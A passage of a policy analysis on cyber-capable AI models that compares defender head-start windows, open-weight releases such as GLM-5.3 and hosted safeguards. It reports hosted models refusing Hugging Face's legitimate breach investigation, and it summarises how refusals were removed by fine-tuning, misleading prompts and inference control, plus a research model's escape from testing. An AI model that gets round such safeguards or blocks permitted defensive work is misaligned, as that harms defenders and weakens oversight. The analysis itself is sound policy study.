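A longer window helps if substitutes arrive slowly. At an arrival rate of 0.95, a five-month window fails 45 percent of the time, and in slightly more than half of those failures, defenders hadn't finished deploying and attackers had no substitute when the developer released the model. At a rate of 3, most failures happen because attackers get a substitute before defenders finish, so a longer window adds little. Doubling it to ten months raises the chance of success from 41 to 45 percent, while doubling the speed of deployment raises it to 60 percent.

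In Commey's extreme example, defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 a year and attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year. A one-year head start then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited one does no better.

The last column also shows how much assuming a constant rate matters. If a substitute always takes five months, defenders have a 65 percent chance. If substitutes arrive at a constant rate and take five months on average, the chance falls to 44 percent, because some arrive in the first few weeks. The constant rate probably overstates the risk that a rival's model arrives early in the window, but theft could happen at any time.

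Commey's formula describes a single typical deployment. It leaves out patches that don't work, differences between defenders, and leaks from the people who got the model early. If an organization depends on ten systems with independent deployments, and each has a 65 percent chance of being ready in time, all ten will be ready only about 1 percent of the time. An attacker may need only one that isn't ready.

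### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The events of 2026 offer a partial test of giving defenders a head start. On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Selected defenders got access through Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could find flaws, turn them into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete attack. Epoch AI later agreed that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses in code.

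Glasswing differs from Commey's defender-first policy because Anthropic has not published the weights. It can show whether defenders used a head start well, but it provides less evidence about the effects of the open release that would normally follow.

Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws with the model, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

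Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maker ships a patch and people install it. Mozilla shipped patches for its 271 flaws, and Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably got the fixes automatically. The total of 10,000 counts only discoveries, so it doesn't show how many of those flaws their makers have patched or how many machines have the patches. If the makers patched only a third of them, the program would still be valuable, but attackers with a similar model could look for the other 6,700 or so.

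The rates in Landolt and colleagues' paper suggest that defenders had little time. A defender with Mythos Preview needs about 10 weeks on average to detect a flaw and ship a patch, and customers need another nine to install it. Most machines would therefore be patched by late August if a team started work on the flaw in early April, but not if it started in July.

Even this may be optimistic, because every customer in the game has the patch after nine weeks, while Verizon's data showed that real organizations often don't finish patching.

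### How attackers' alternatives improved during the window

Attackers could also get better tools between April and August. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI rated that model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues gave their attacker this level of capability from the start, so GLM-5.2 does not contradict their assumption. But anyone could run GLM-5.2 privately, whereas Opus 4.6 was a hosted model that Anthropic could monitor. Kimi K3, released in late July, was stronger than GLM-5.2.

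Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy matters more than Mythos Preview's extra skill. Criminals could use a private model to manage teams of hacking agents, each working through the stages of a break-in with little supervision. If Saxe is right, Glasswing protected people from the more capable model while criminals were already getting what they needed from a weaker one.

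Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. The security company Aisle claimed that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests. The head start in finding bugs may therefore have been short or nonexistent. Mythos Preview had a clearer lead in building exploits, and the question is how long that lead lasted.

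### How close GLM-5.3 came

On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained on cyber tasks. The company published the weights about two weeks later, roughly 20 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has a permissive licence and 320 billion parameters. It is about a ninth the size of Kimi K3, so many more people can run it.

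The table shows the main results from several organizations that have tested the model. CyberGym measures whether a model can find known flaws, and ExploitBench measures whether it can build attacks on them.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym score | 84.5% | 83.8% for Mythos 5 |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score | 54.4% | 78.0% for Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview |
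| Irregular | Attack scenarios with several stages | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, on a different set |
| CAISI | Combined cyber benchmarks | about 4 months behind | leading US models |

Z.ai's own results suggest that GLM-5.3 was about as good at finding flaws as Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, but clearly worse at exploiting them. Nobody had independently verified these results when Baptista and Chen reported them for Reuters.

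*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes in detail Anthropic's results on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 completed an exploit in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 12 percent is much lower than Z.ai's figure of 54.4 percent on the same benchmark, probably because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while the benchmark also tracks progress toward one. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had managed.

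Anthropic benefits commercially if these findings lead customers and officials to see an open rival as dangerous, and it designed the second test. But it gains nothing from admitting that a free model nearly matches one it considered too dangerous to sell.

CAISI's September 17 assessment gives some independent support. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released and estimated that it was four months behind the leading American models, some of which were available only to vetted users. Barry, using a different index, estimated a lag of six to seven months. If the longer estimate is more accurate, GLM-5.3 was a somewhat weaker substitute for Mythos Preview than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

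The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. The model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In those three, it moved between machines and wrote its own tools for extracting data. Three in 13 is low for a criminal who needs a particular attack to succeed, but it may be enough for one who can choose among many targets.

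Irregular also inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. Comparing the two versions makes an inserted flaw easy to spot, but it doesn't help with an undiscovered flaw, which is already in the original. GLM-5.3 may therefore be worse at finding new flaws than some test scores suggest.

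In one session with Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 worked for a day with less than an hour of human attention and found several previously unknown flaws in a browser. It combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two flaws that were already public, using $20.40 and 20 minutes of a researcher's time. This second attack threatens people who have not yet installed a patch, so a head start can fail even when defenders find and fix the flaw.

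GLM-5.3 was thus a good substitute for some of what Mythos Preview could do, particularly building exploits for browsers. If we treat it as a full substitute that arrived after about five months, Commey's formula gives each deployment a 65 percent chance of having been ready. That figure assumes a deployment rate of 2.5 a year, and at half that rate it would be 41 percent.

### Two weeks for Z.ai's partners

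Z.ai briefly gave defenders access first. It delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KrASIA reports that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive cyber functions to these partners and verified users.

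Z.ai did more than Moonshot AI, which let anyone use Kimi K3 before its weights were released. But two weeks is long enough to evaluate a model and far too short for most defenders to fix the flaws it finds. At Commey's deployment rate, a two-week head start succeeds 9 percent of the time. Anthropic's researchers also used simple techniques to get past the safeguards that Z.ai strengthened in those two weeks.

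Z.ai did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In the company's defense, publishing after two weeks gave up little protection if other open models were about to catch up anyway. Z.ai also warned the public in advance about the model's abilities, which gave every defender some notice.

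### Evidence from real attacks

All the results in the table come from tests, so they don't show whether criminals have used GLM-5.3 successfully. VulnCheck's figures on real exploitation end in June 2026, two months before the model came out. They cover the first months of Glasswing but not what happened when the defenders' head start ended.

Chmura predicted in April that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months. Glasswing may have added to this danger, because attackers could study the patches its partners shipped. Someone checking the prediction should count the flaws patched between April and August that attackers began to exploit after the patch came out.

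Even good data on attacks will be hard to interpret. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no record with Z.ai, and a victim usually cannot tell which model an attacker used. Attacks might stay rare only because attackers are slow to adopt the model, and if attacks increase, the increase might still have been larger without Glasswing.

### Who was left out

A window can only help people whose systems the selected defenders protect. Defensive reach is the share and variety of exposed systems whose defenders can use the model. In Commey's baseline, it is 0.48 during a window and 1.00 after an open release. If we read 0.48 as a simple share, a 55 percent chance of success means about 26 percent of all exposed systems are protected in time.

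Some people who never got access to Mythos Preview still benefited from it. Mozilla fixed Firefox for its users, so they didn't need the model themselves. The same is true for anyone using widely shared software that a partner checks and that updates automatically. Organizations with custom software probably got no such help, and volunteer maintainers outside the program could not use the model on their own projects.

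Foreign defenders had a further problem. After the June licensing order, Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, was available only to approved American institutions. Limiting a head start to American defenders leaves gaps even in American defenses, because American companies depend on software maintained in many countries.

Excluded defenders sometimes turned to open models. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, used GLM-5.2 to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct the attack. The model's release also gave criminals a hacking tool they could run privately.

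Admitting more defenders would widen the reach but create more chances for a leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1 percent chance a year of letting an attacker in, for example through a stolen account. Fifty recipients would then add about 0.5 a year to the attackers' baseline substitution rate of 0.95, which would lower the head start's chance of success over five months only from 0.55 to 0.51. With 500 recipients, the chance would fall to 0.29. If 50 recipients protected 30 percent of exposed systems and 500 protected 60 percent, the overall benefit would be nearly the same, at 15 percent of systems with 50 recipients and 17 percent with 500.

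These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the form of access matters. Defenders who use a hosted model cannot leak its weights, and the developer can close a stolen account. A developer can therefore give early access to many more defenders by hosting the model than by sending each of them the weights.

### When the closed models move ahead again

GLM-5.3 eliminated most of Mythos Preview's advantage, but closed models kept improving. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed nine of the ten attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. That is a much higher share than GLM-5.3's three of 13, although the tests were not identical. OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, so defenders who register can get a new head start with each generation.

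How much a head start helps depends on how long open models take to catch up. If they always follow after four months, as CAISI estimated for GLM-5.3, a deployment at Commey's rate has a 57 percent chance of being ready before they arrive. If they always follow after seven months, the upper end of Barry's estimate, the chance is 77 percent. The disagreement between the two estimates is therefore worth resolving before anyone decides how long defenders have.

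Early access to a model gives defenders time to secure computer systems, which is what a column in Lawfare argues governments should concentrate on. The column also argues that keeping such models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, but its argument is stronger against permanent restriction, or against a head start in which defenders list flaws and fix few of them.

### What would show that a head start worked

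Commey suggests tying a window to milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organizations that could not otherwise ship a fix. For Glasswing, this would mean recording when a partner found each flaw, when the maker shipped a patch and what share of machines had installed it by the end of August. The partners must already hold much of this information, and publishing totals would not reveal individual flaws to attackers.

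Those records would still not show how many of the fixed flaws attackers could have used. Evaluators could find out by running GLM-5.3 on two versions of the same programs, the one in use in early April and the one most people were using when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Any flaw that GLM-5.3 can exploit only in the older version is one that defenders closed in time. Software makers remove some flaws without help from Mythos Preview, so the evaluators should repeat the comparison on similar programs that no Glasswing partner had examined. If both groups of programs improved equally, the head start made little difference.

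There is already some evidence of what defenders missed during their head start. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 found browser flaws that were still there after defenders had had an equally or more capable model for months. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in graphics drivers, wireless drivers and the software of network devices. Network devices are a particular concern because their owners often update them late or never. Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the code's maintainers, who can now fix them, but anyone else with the weights could have found them first.

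## What safeguards achieve on open and on hosted models

Developers try to limit misuse with safeguards such as trained refusals, filters on requests and checks on who may open an account. These prevent some misuse but also obstruct some legitimate work. An analyst has to estimate the two effects separately, because one gives little indication of the other. For example, a model that refuses 90 percent of criminals' requests to attack a network might refuse 1 percent or 50 percent of a security team's requests.

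Commey's model uses one number for the share of opportunistic misuse that default safeguards deter and another for the share of defensive work they obstruct. Commey chose both values for illustration, but tests of GLM-5.3 provide some evidence on the first.

### What it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

As released, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests in standard tests. Fasano and colleagues then altered the weights to remove this behavior. The work took about 2,200 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. On three sets of harmful requests, the altered model refused only 3, 2 and 12 percent. It did about as well as the original on science questions, and its scores on some cyber tests fell by only a few percent.

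Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) attributes the 2,200 hours to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. If so, altering the full model would probably cost more. A state or a large criminal group could easily afford it either way. Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions within days of the release, so most people don't have to pay at all.

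The researchers also tried to get the model to do harmful work in simulated attacks, making 50 attempts with each approach. A misleading request worked 64 percent of the time. An approach that requires control over the software running the model worked 92 percent of the time, and the altered version of the model complied in every attempt.

Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That is accurate for a sophisticated adversary but overstated for someone who gives up when the model refuses a direct request.

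### Why removable refusals can still deter people

Even a small obstacle may stop some opportunistic attackers. They may not know that altered versions of a model exist, may not trust a file from a stranger, or may lose interest after the model refuses a request. Nobody has published a measurement of how many give up.

As a rough illustration based on the tests of GLM-5.3, suppose the model refuses 90 percent of direct requests, and half of the people it refuses then try a misleading one, which works 64 percent of the time. The refusals would stop 61 percent of opportunistic attackers (0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.64)), close to the 62 percent that Commey assumes. If everyone who was refused tried one misleading request, the figure would fall to 32 percent, and further attempts would lower it again. The deterrent effect therefore depends heavily on how persistent people are, which tests of the model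 cannot measure.

The cost also depends on where the model runs. Tom's Hardware estimates that GLM-5.3 needs about eight Nvidia H200 processors, which rent for roughly $30 an hour in total. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That would deter most casual attackers, but the estimate is probably far too high for many uses because it assumes that one user occupies the whole cluster with a single stream of text. Hosting companies serve many customers on the same machines. AISI estimated that generating as many tokens with GLM-5.2 would cost only $46.

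An opportunistic attacker will therefore usually use a large open model through a hosting company. If that company runs the original version, the default refusals still apply, and the company can add its own filters. A less careful company might offer an altered version. An attacker can download an altered version of a small model and run it on a personal computer, so default refusals probably deter fewer people from misusing small models.

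### When default safeguards are worth the obstruction

Commey compares two immediate open releases of the same model, one with default safeguards and one with minimal restriction. Sophisticated adversaries get the same benefit from both, so they drop out of the comparison. In the simpler version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the release with safeguards is better when this expression is positive:

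(δm − βfd + b₁ − b₂) / ρ + I₂ − I₁

Its parts have these meanings and baseline values:

- δ is the share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter (0.62), and m is the yearly harm from such misuse without them (also 0.62).
- f is the share of defensive work that safeguards obstruct (0.13), and d is the defenders' capability (1.50). Of that capability, 0.95 comes from using the model directly and 0.55 from having many different people take part.
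- β is the harm that one unit of defensive capability prevents. Commey gives no baseline value for it, so the calculation below uses 1.
- b₁ and b₂ are the yearly benefits outside security, with safeguards (0.34) and without (0.40).
- ρ is the discount rate (0.35), and dividing by it turns a constant yearly amount into a total over all future years.
- I₁ and I₂ are the one-time losses from irreversibility, with safeguards (0.38) and without (0.52).

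With these values, safeguards prevent 0.384 units of misuse a year. They also reduce protection by 0.195 units and other benefits by 0.06, leaving a net gain of 0.129 a year. Dividing this gain by 0.35 gives 0.37, and the difference in irreversibility adds 0.14, so safeguarded release is ahead by 0.51. The table shows how this lead changes with the assumptions.

| Change from the baseline | Lead of safeguarded release |
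|---|---|
| None | 0.51 |
| Irreversibility costs the same in both releases | 0.37 |
| Safeguards obstruct 26% of defensive work | −0.05 |
| Safeguards deter 31% of opportunistic misuse | −0.04 |
| Safeguards deter 31% and obstruct 6.5% | 0.24 |

With the other values unchanged, safeguards must deter at least 33 percent of opportunistic misuse to be worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, refusals stopped 61 percent of attackers when half of them tried again, but only 32 percent, just below the threshold, when all of them did. Attackers' persistence alone could therefore change which of the two releases to choose.

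The last row describes what might happen once altered copies circulate. Some attackers would switch to them, but so would some of the defenders whose work the refusals obstruct. If both effects fall by half, safeguards are still worthwhile, but by a smaller margin. If everyone used altered copies, the two policies would have almost the same effects.

Commey assigns safeguarded release a lower irreversibility cost, which is open to doubt. People can remove the safeguards at any time after publication, so the lasting danger may be much the same with or without them. Safeguarded release still comes out ahead in the second row, which leaves out that difference.

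β matters too. Safeguards stop being worthwhile once a unit of defensive capability prevents more than about 1.9 units of harm. Commey's full model points the other way. There, harm grows faster as attackers pull further ahead of defenders, and at the baseline defenders have a slight lead, so losing some of their capability costs only about 0.08 a year. Safeguarded release is then ahead by 0.84.

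### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusals are easy to remove because the underlying knowledge is still in the model. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a second model to select which of those to drop. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

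The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens (around 225 million words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier kinds of safeguards, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably decline. For an attacker, collecting that much specialized text and paying for the training would be much harder than removing refusals from GLM-5.3, though a state with its own weapons scientists might still manage it.

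Filtering works much less well when someone supplies the missing information at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous material in a prompt, for example from a search tool. Many people now use models that can search the web and read documents, so the protection is strongest for information that is hard to find. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology it needs to be useful to doctors and researchers.

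Filtering training data suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers on making a virus more dangerous and keep most other biology text. A model's skill at finding software flaws comes largely from understanding software, so removing the relevant text would also make the model worse at programming.

Filtering limits legitimate users too. A hosted service can give a vaccine laboratory answers that it refuses to other customers, but a filtered model lacks the knowledge no matter who uses it. The laboratory can give the model its own papers, but an attacker could get around the filter the same way. Before training, the developer also has to decide what to remove, and correcting a mistake may mean training the model again.

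### What OpenAI's test of gpt-oss could establish

A developer that expects people to remove its model's safeguards can remove them itself before release and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, after filtering some hazardous material out of the training data. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, trained the model to do as well as possible on biological and cyber tasks. For biology they let it browse the web, and for cyber they trained it on hacking challenges in which it could run code.

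Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The researchers thought the release would at most slightly increase what people could do in biology with open models.

This test is much more informative than one that leaves the model's refusals in place, since a sophisticated adversary will remove them. Besides removing refusals, the test includes extra training, which can add skills that the released model lacks. If the altered model had been clearly dangerous, OpenAI would have had strong evidence against publishing the original.

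A reassuring result is weaker evidence, because it shows only what one team achieved with the methods and budget it had in 2025. Anyone with the weights can try again with better data or later techniques. A developer can repeat the test every year, but it cannot withdraw the model once the weights are out. The safety researcher David Krueger made a similar point about AI tests in general to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026, saying that tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang).

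On the test of practical biology knowledge, gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3, OpenAI's closed model. That gap is less reassuring because the best models were already within five points of the estimated performance of human experts. The comparison shows that gpt-oss was less capable than o3, but it doesn't show that attackers could get the same help from o3, which was a hosted model.

### How hosted services limit misuse

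Hosted providers limit misuse mainly by screening customers, monitoring use and withdrawing access. For example, a separate system monitors requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 and sends those it judges to be about offensive hacking, biology or distillation to a weaker model. Vetted defenders can use the full capabilities through Mythos 5. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that this rerouting happens less than 5 percent of the time, and that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the safeguards without finding one. However, someone who wants help with one particular attack doesn't need a universal method. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to report any ways they find around the cyber safeguards.

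The three approaches used in the simulated attacks on GLM-5.3 did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Two were impossible because Anthropic's customers cannot change the weights or control how the model runs. The third, a misleading request, failed. However, Anthropic was testing its own product with approaches it had chosen. Even if Claude refused 50 out of 50 such requests, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6 percent, and a determined attacker can keep trying.

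A filter that blocks few requests overall can still be a serious problem for some customers. Suppose a service gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 2 percent of the rest. It would block 950 malicious requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones, so about 95 percent of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Most customers would never notice, because the mistakes would fall mainly on people whose work looks like an attack, such as security researchers, who could have far more than 2 percent of their legitimate requests blocked.

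### Evidence that hosted safeguards leak

Some attackers get past the safeguards on hosted models anyway. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an intruder who took over a server and used it to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's working files, which showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted coding tool, had driven most of the attacks, with some help from OpenAI's Codex. The files are direct evidence that a criminal used leading hosted models in real break-ins. They don't show how often this happens, because they come from one successful intruder and contain no record of the people the providers stopped.

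Users can also evade account screening. In the distillation campaign that Anthropic reported in February 2026, 24,000 fraudulent accounts collected 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach. Each account can look ordinary by itself, so a provider may have to detect links between accounts.

Withdrawal works quickly, but it can cut off more users than intended. When the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had to switch it off for everybody. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the shutdown raised concerns about the reliability of American AI services. Withdrawal also comes too late for anyone an attacker has already harmed.

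Safeguards on a hosted service don't protect against a model that escapes from the developer's own tests. The test behind the July break-in at Hugging Face ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI, in its technical report, attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model it used only internally. Neither refusing customers' requests nor keeping the weights private would have stopped it, because no customer was involved and the intrusion didn't require copying the weights.

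Hosted safeguards are still stronger than open ones, because a hosted provider can fix a weakness for every user. This advantage is greatest when the provider detects misuse quickly, and much smaller when it learns of an attack only from a victim.

### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

The same incident shows how safeguards can obstruct defenders. An AI system that sorted Hugging Face's security alerts drew attention to the intrusion. The attacker had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

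Safeguards on hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of an intrusion because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not name the models, but the company's later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Software agents based on the model identified the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company. OpenAI partly supports this account, saying that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open models when the two companies made contact.

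Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models let the company work "without asking anyone's permission". His company distributes open models, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize this. But the account is also easy to explain, because a filter that receives only a list of attack commands has little basis for distinguishing someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

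One case is not enough to tell how often this happens. Nobody tested several hosted and open models on the same records under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether other providers would have refused the records or how much GLM-5.2 improved on the alternatives. The days saved appear to be measured against Hugging Face's usual methods, and a hosted model that accepted the records might have been just as fast. It is also unknown how long Anthropic would have taken to lift the restriction for a customer in an emergency.

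The case is also weak evidence for publishing more capable models. Hugging Face did the work with a model that was already public, and anyone who has a copy can keep using it for the same kind of work. A new release would help such investigators only if it could do something GLM-5.2 cannot or ran on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

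### Emergency access and self-hosted fallbacks

Hosted providers could relax their filters for verified incident responders. Commey proposes limiting this access to a particular case and a separate workspace, with records that nobody can secretly alter and a review afterwards. The provider would know who was asking, so it would not have to judge a request by its text alone.

The greatest weakness of emergency access is that an intruder may already control the victim's accounts. The attacker at Hugging Face had stolen credentials, and a similar attacker might use them to request access. Commey therefore recommends testing the system against stolen credentials. A provider could confirm each request by phone with a person it had verified beforehand, though callers can deceive staff too. The provider would also need people available at all hours, because an intruder could spread over a weekend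 while a request waited for approval. The victim would still have to send its records to an outside company.

The other remedy is for an organization to keep a model ready on its own machines, as Hugging Face recommends. The organization would test the model beforehand on old attack records to check that it doesn't refuse them and makes few mistakes. Renting enough processors to run GLM-5.3 for a 48-hour weekend would cost roughly $1,450, based on Tom's Hardware's figure of about $30 an hour. Many companies could afford that, but a small one may have nobody who can set the model up. Records on rented machines are also no longer entirely under the company's control.

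Commey suggests that a developer could supply a vetted fallback model to operators of critical infrastructure without publishing the weights. This would keep the model from opportunistic attackers, at least at first, but each additional copy is one more that someone could steal. It would also help only the organizations that the developer selects. Volunteers and small companies would still depend on public weights or on a provider's emergency service.

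Commey names three things that would help in choosing between these remedies: how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive records can stay inside the organization. Providers could measure the first two in drills with known security teams. Even frequent refusals would do little damage if overrides took ten minutes, but if they took three days, a team with no fallback would lack a suitable model for most of an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

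## Counting what openness gives and what closedness costs

An analysis that counts only misuse can never favor release. Publishing a model either gives attackers something new or changes nothing for them, so withholding it always does at least as well. An analysis that counts only access has the opposite bias and would favor publishing even a model that helps people make a dangerous virus. CSET notes that when the effects of open models are uncertain, people tend to rely on the benefits or risks in whichever area they care about most. A security agency and a university could therefore each leave out half of the comparison.

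Leaving out the benefits of openness can reverse a ranking. Commey assigns each policy a yearly benefit outside security, which includes privacy, competition and local control. It is 0.08 for hosted access, 0.34 for open weights with safeguards and 0.40 for open weights with minimal restriction. At the baseline discount rate, the advantage of safeguarded release over hosted access on these benefits totals 0.74. In the full comparison, safeguarded release wins by only 0.35, so without these benefits hosted access would win by about 0.4. Counting only these benefits would put minimally restricted release first, although it comes last in the full comparison.

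Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values for the model's inputs. Hosted access was the best policy in 31.5 percent of the combinations where the benefits of openness were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5 percent of those where they were in the highest quarter. Its share fell less, from 25.3 to 12.9 percent, between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for adversaries' substitution rate. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, but they suggest that a poor estimate of the benefits can distort the choice of policy as much as a poor estimate of the substitution rate.

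### What users save

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares the prices and use of open and closed models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models cost 87 percent less on average, at $0.23 per million tokens compared with $1.86, and scored about 90 percent as high as closed models on a test of graduate-level science. Competition explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Despite their lower prices, open models handled only 21 percent of the tokens and earned 4 percent of the revenue.

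To estimate how much users could have saved, Nagle and Yue looked each week for closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a higher benchmark score. If everyone had switched, average prices would have fallen by about 71 percent, saving users $24.8 billion in 2025 in a market estimated at $35.1 billion. They also calculated that users of open models actually saved between $0.35 billion and $1.23 billion compared with what they would have paid for closed models that were at least as good.

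Neither figure measures the benefit of releasing one more model. People missed out on the $24.8 billion in savings even though open models were already available, so another release would not by itself produce it. The smaller figure is what all open models saved, and a new one would add only a fraction of that. An analyst who subtracts what existing models already contribute when estimating the harm of a release has to do the same for the benefit.

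Customers' savings from open models also overstate the gain to society. If a company pays a provider a million dollars less for the same service, and the provider's costs stay the same, the company gains what the provider loses. Society gains if the lower price lets people do work they would otherwise have skipped, or if the cheaper model needs less computing power. Some customers had reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability that benchmarks don't measure or the cost of switching.

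The estimates also omit models that people run on their own machines or fine-tune, and research that builds on published models. These omissions make the estimates too low, and Nagle and Yue think the missing benefits could exceed the savings they measured. OpenRouter handles only about 1 percent of the market, so any estimate for the whole economy is rough.

The usage figures are already out of date. Tunguz (2026), an investor, found that open-weight models handled 69 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of mid-2026. At 2025's average prices, that share of tokens would account for only about a fifth of spending. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models earn their money from the most valuable knowledge work, while the open-model economy will take far longer to develop. People are probably saving much more with open models than they were in 2025, and missing out on less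 of what they could save. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may have moved to open models sooner than everyone else.

### Research, privacy and local adaptation

A researcher with only hosted access can study a model's answers, but one with the weights can also examine the calculations behind an answer and change them to see what happens. Anthropic's measurement of how cheaply someone could remove GLM-5.3's refusals was possible only because Z.ai had published the weights.

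But much of this research doesn't need the newest model. The experiment on leaving biological knowledge out of training used models with 6.9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. A new release helps researchers most if it has an ability or a flaw that older open models lack. A developer could also let selected researchers work with the weights on secure machines, although the developer would then decide who may look for its mistakes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

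Companies and volunteers adapt open models on a large scale. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The count shows wide interest in the derivatives but not their value, since some may have hardly any users. Other benefits are even harder to foresee. The July letter hosted by Microsoft points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet, a benefit nobody could have included in a cost-benefit analysis in the 1980s.

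Privacy can conflict with the monitoring that makes hosted models safer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate ways around the safeguards. The company admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs for us with customers". A hospital or law firm may be unable to accept 30-day data retention.

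A hospital with the hardware can avoid the problem by running an open model locally. According to Commey, the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 processors for Kimi K3. A small hospital could therefore run gpt-oss and keep its records in the building. To use K3, it would have to send them to a hosting company, though it could choose the company and the country.

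### When a provider withdraws a model

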